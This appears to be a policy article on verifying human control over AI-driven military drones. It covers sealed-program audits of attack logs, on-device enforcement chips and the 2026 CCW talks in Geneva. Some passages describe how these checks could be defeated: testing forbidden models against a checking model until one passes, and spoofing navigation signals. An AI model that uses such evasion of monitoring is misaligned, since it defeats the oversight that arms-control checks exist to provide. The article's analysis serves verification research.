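Human experts examining the records that A opens would inevitably learn things about A's operations, staff and equipment that are unrelated to the rule. Altmann's delay makes information about a particular battle less dangerous. But a drone may stay in service for ten years, so knowing how well its camera works at night is as useful to B after one year as on the first day.

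A computer could examine the records instead, in a facility that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. A and B would first read the program and agree on it. A would then bring its records in encrypted form, and B could bring satellite pictures that it doesn't want A to see. The program would check the records against the root, apply the agreed rule to all the evidence, and print only "compliant" or "not compliant", so neither side would see the other's raw data. Both sides would then watch technicians destroy the storage.

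This is an information barrier for digital records, and it would need the same certification and authentication as a warhead detector. It is not yet clear that rivals could build such a facility, or monitor it continuously without giving each other new ways to spy. Even if they could, the program could apply only rules that A and B can express in code:

| Rule | What the program needs | Can a program decide? |
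|---|---|---|
| An operator's order came before the shot | The linked records of console and drone | Yes |
| The target was on the screen for at least ten seconds | The console's record | Yes |
| The attack took place inside an agreed area | The drone's position | Yes, if the position data is true |
| The target was a military vehicle | Images, and perhaps other intelligence | Sometimes, with errors |
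| The expected harm to civilians was not excessive | Everything the commander knew, and the importance of the target | No agreed method exists |

The last two rules come closest to what the law requires. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that parties to a conflict must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. If a commander expected an attack on a bridge to kill two civilians, a program would need information about how much the bridge mattered that day to assess whether the harm was disproportionate. To assess the precautions, it would need information about whether A could have attacked at a quieter hour. Little of this is in the drone's data, and states have never agreed on how many civilian deaths an attack on a bridge can justify. A and B could train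 an AI model on the past decisions of military lawyers, but they would first have to agree on which lawyers' decisions to use, and then verify the model.

A and B would probably still need human experts for legal questions, which would reduce secrecy. An inquiry years after the event could still deter some misuse or help establish what the law requires. But the longer A is allowed to delay the inquiry, the less B can rely on it to reveal a violation while it still matters.

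### Rules enforced on the device

The drone could also enforce a rule itself, preventing violations instead of documenting them. Civilian satellite-navigation receivers already do this in a simple way. They have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide a ballistic missile.

A chip in A's drone might similarly block any attack within 500 meters of a hospital on an agreed list. This check would need very little computing power, but it would give B a new way to interfere. B could broadcast false navigation signals so that A's drones calculate that they are beside a hospital, which would prevent all of them from firing.

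Rules about the AI's behavior would be harder to enforce. If a second model had to check every decision of the first and needed as much computation, the drone could process only half as many images. A would also possess the checking model, and could test forbidden models against it in a laboratory until one passed. And a military is unlikely to accept a weapon that might stop working in combat because the checking model made an error.

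The release module is also a form of enforcement, but it avoids most of these problems because it only checks a signature. It can't identify who or what is using the signing key. A log gives B some evidence of this, and the drone keeps working even if the evidence is bad. A is therefore more likely to accept logging than a chip that evaluates its AI in flight, although B learns of a violation only after the attack.

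### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

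About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among the states opposed. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to procedural rules, and the parties reached a compromise only after 4 a.m. on November 21.

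*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, pointing out that 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

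InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the consensus framework. Such a process might produce stricter rules faster, but the military powers whose weapons other countries would most want to check would probably not take part.

None of these reports mentions a provision for verification, either in the elements the experts had agreed or in their new mandate. Altmann remarked in 2024 that verifiability did not yet play a prominent role in this debate, unlike in earlier arms control. The discussions have instead tended toward procedures that each state adopts for itself, and other states see very little of how it applies them.

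An instrument without verification would have precedents in the same convention. Gubrud and Altmann note that the convention's bans on blinding lasers and on fragments that X-rays can't detect have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. But those weapons can leave physical evidence in their victims. An explosion looks the same whether a person or a program ordered it, so a state that breaks a rule on human control has less reason to fear discovery.

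States could begin keeping verifiable records before they agree on a treaty. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, uses "demonstrative verification" to mean a state's unilateral efforts to prove that it is keeping its commitments where no formal treaty exists. Altmann suggests that states keep secure records of attacks as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary to hold the hashes and confirm that a recording is authentic. A could deposit a daily root with a neutral country, and if B accused it of an autonomous attack, A could open only the record of that attack. However, B could not force A to open it.
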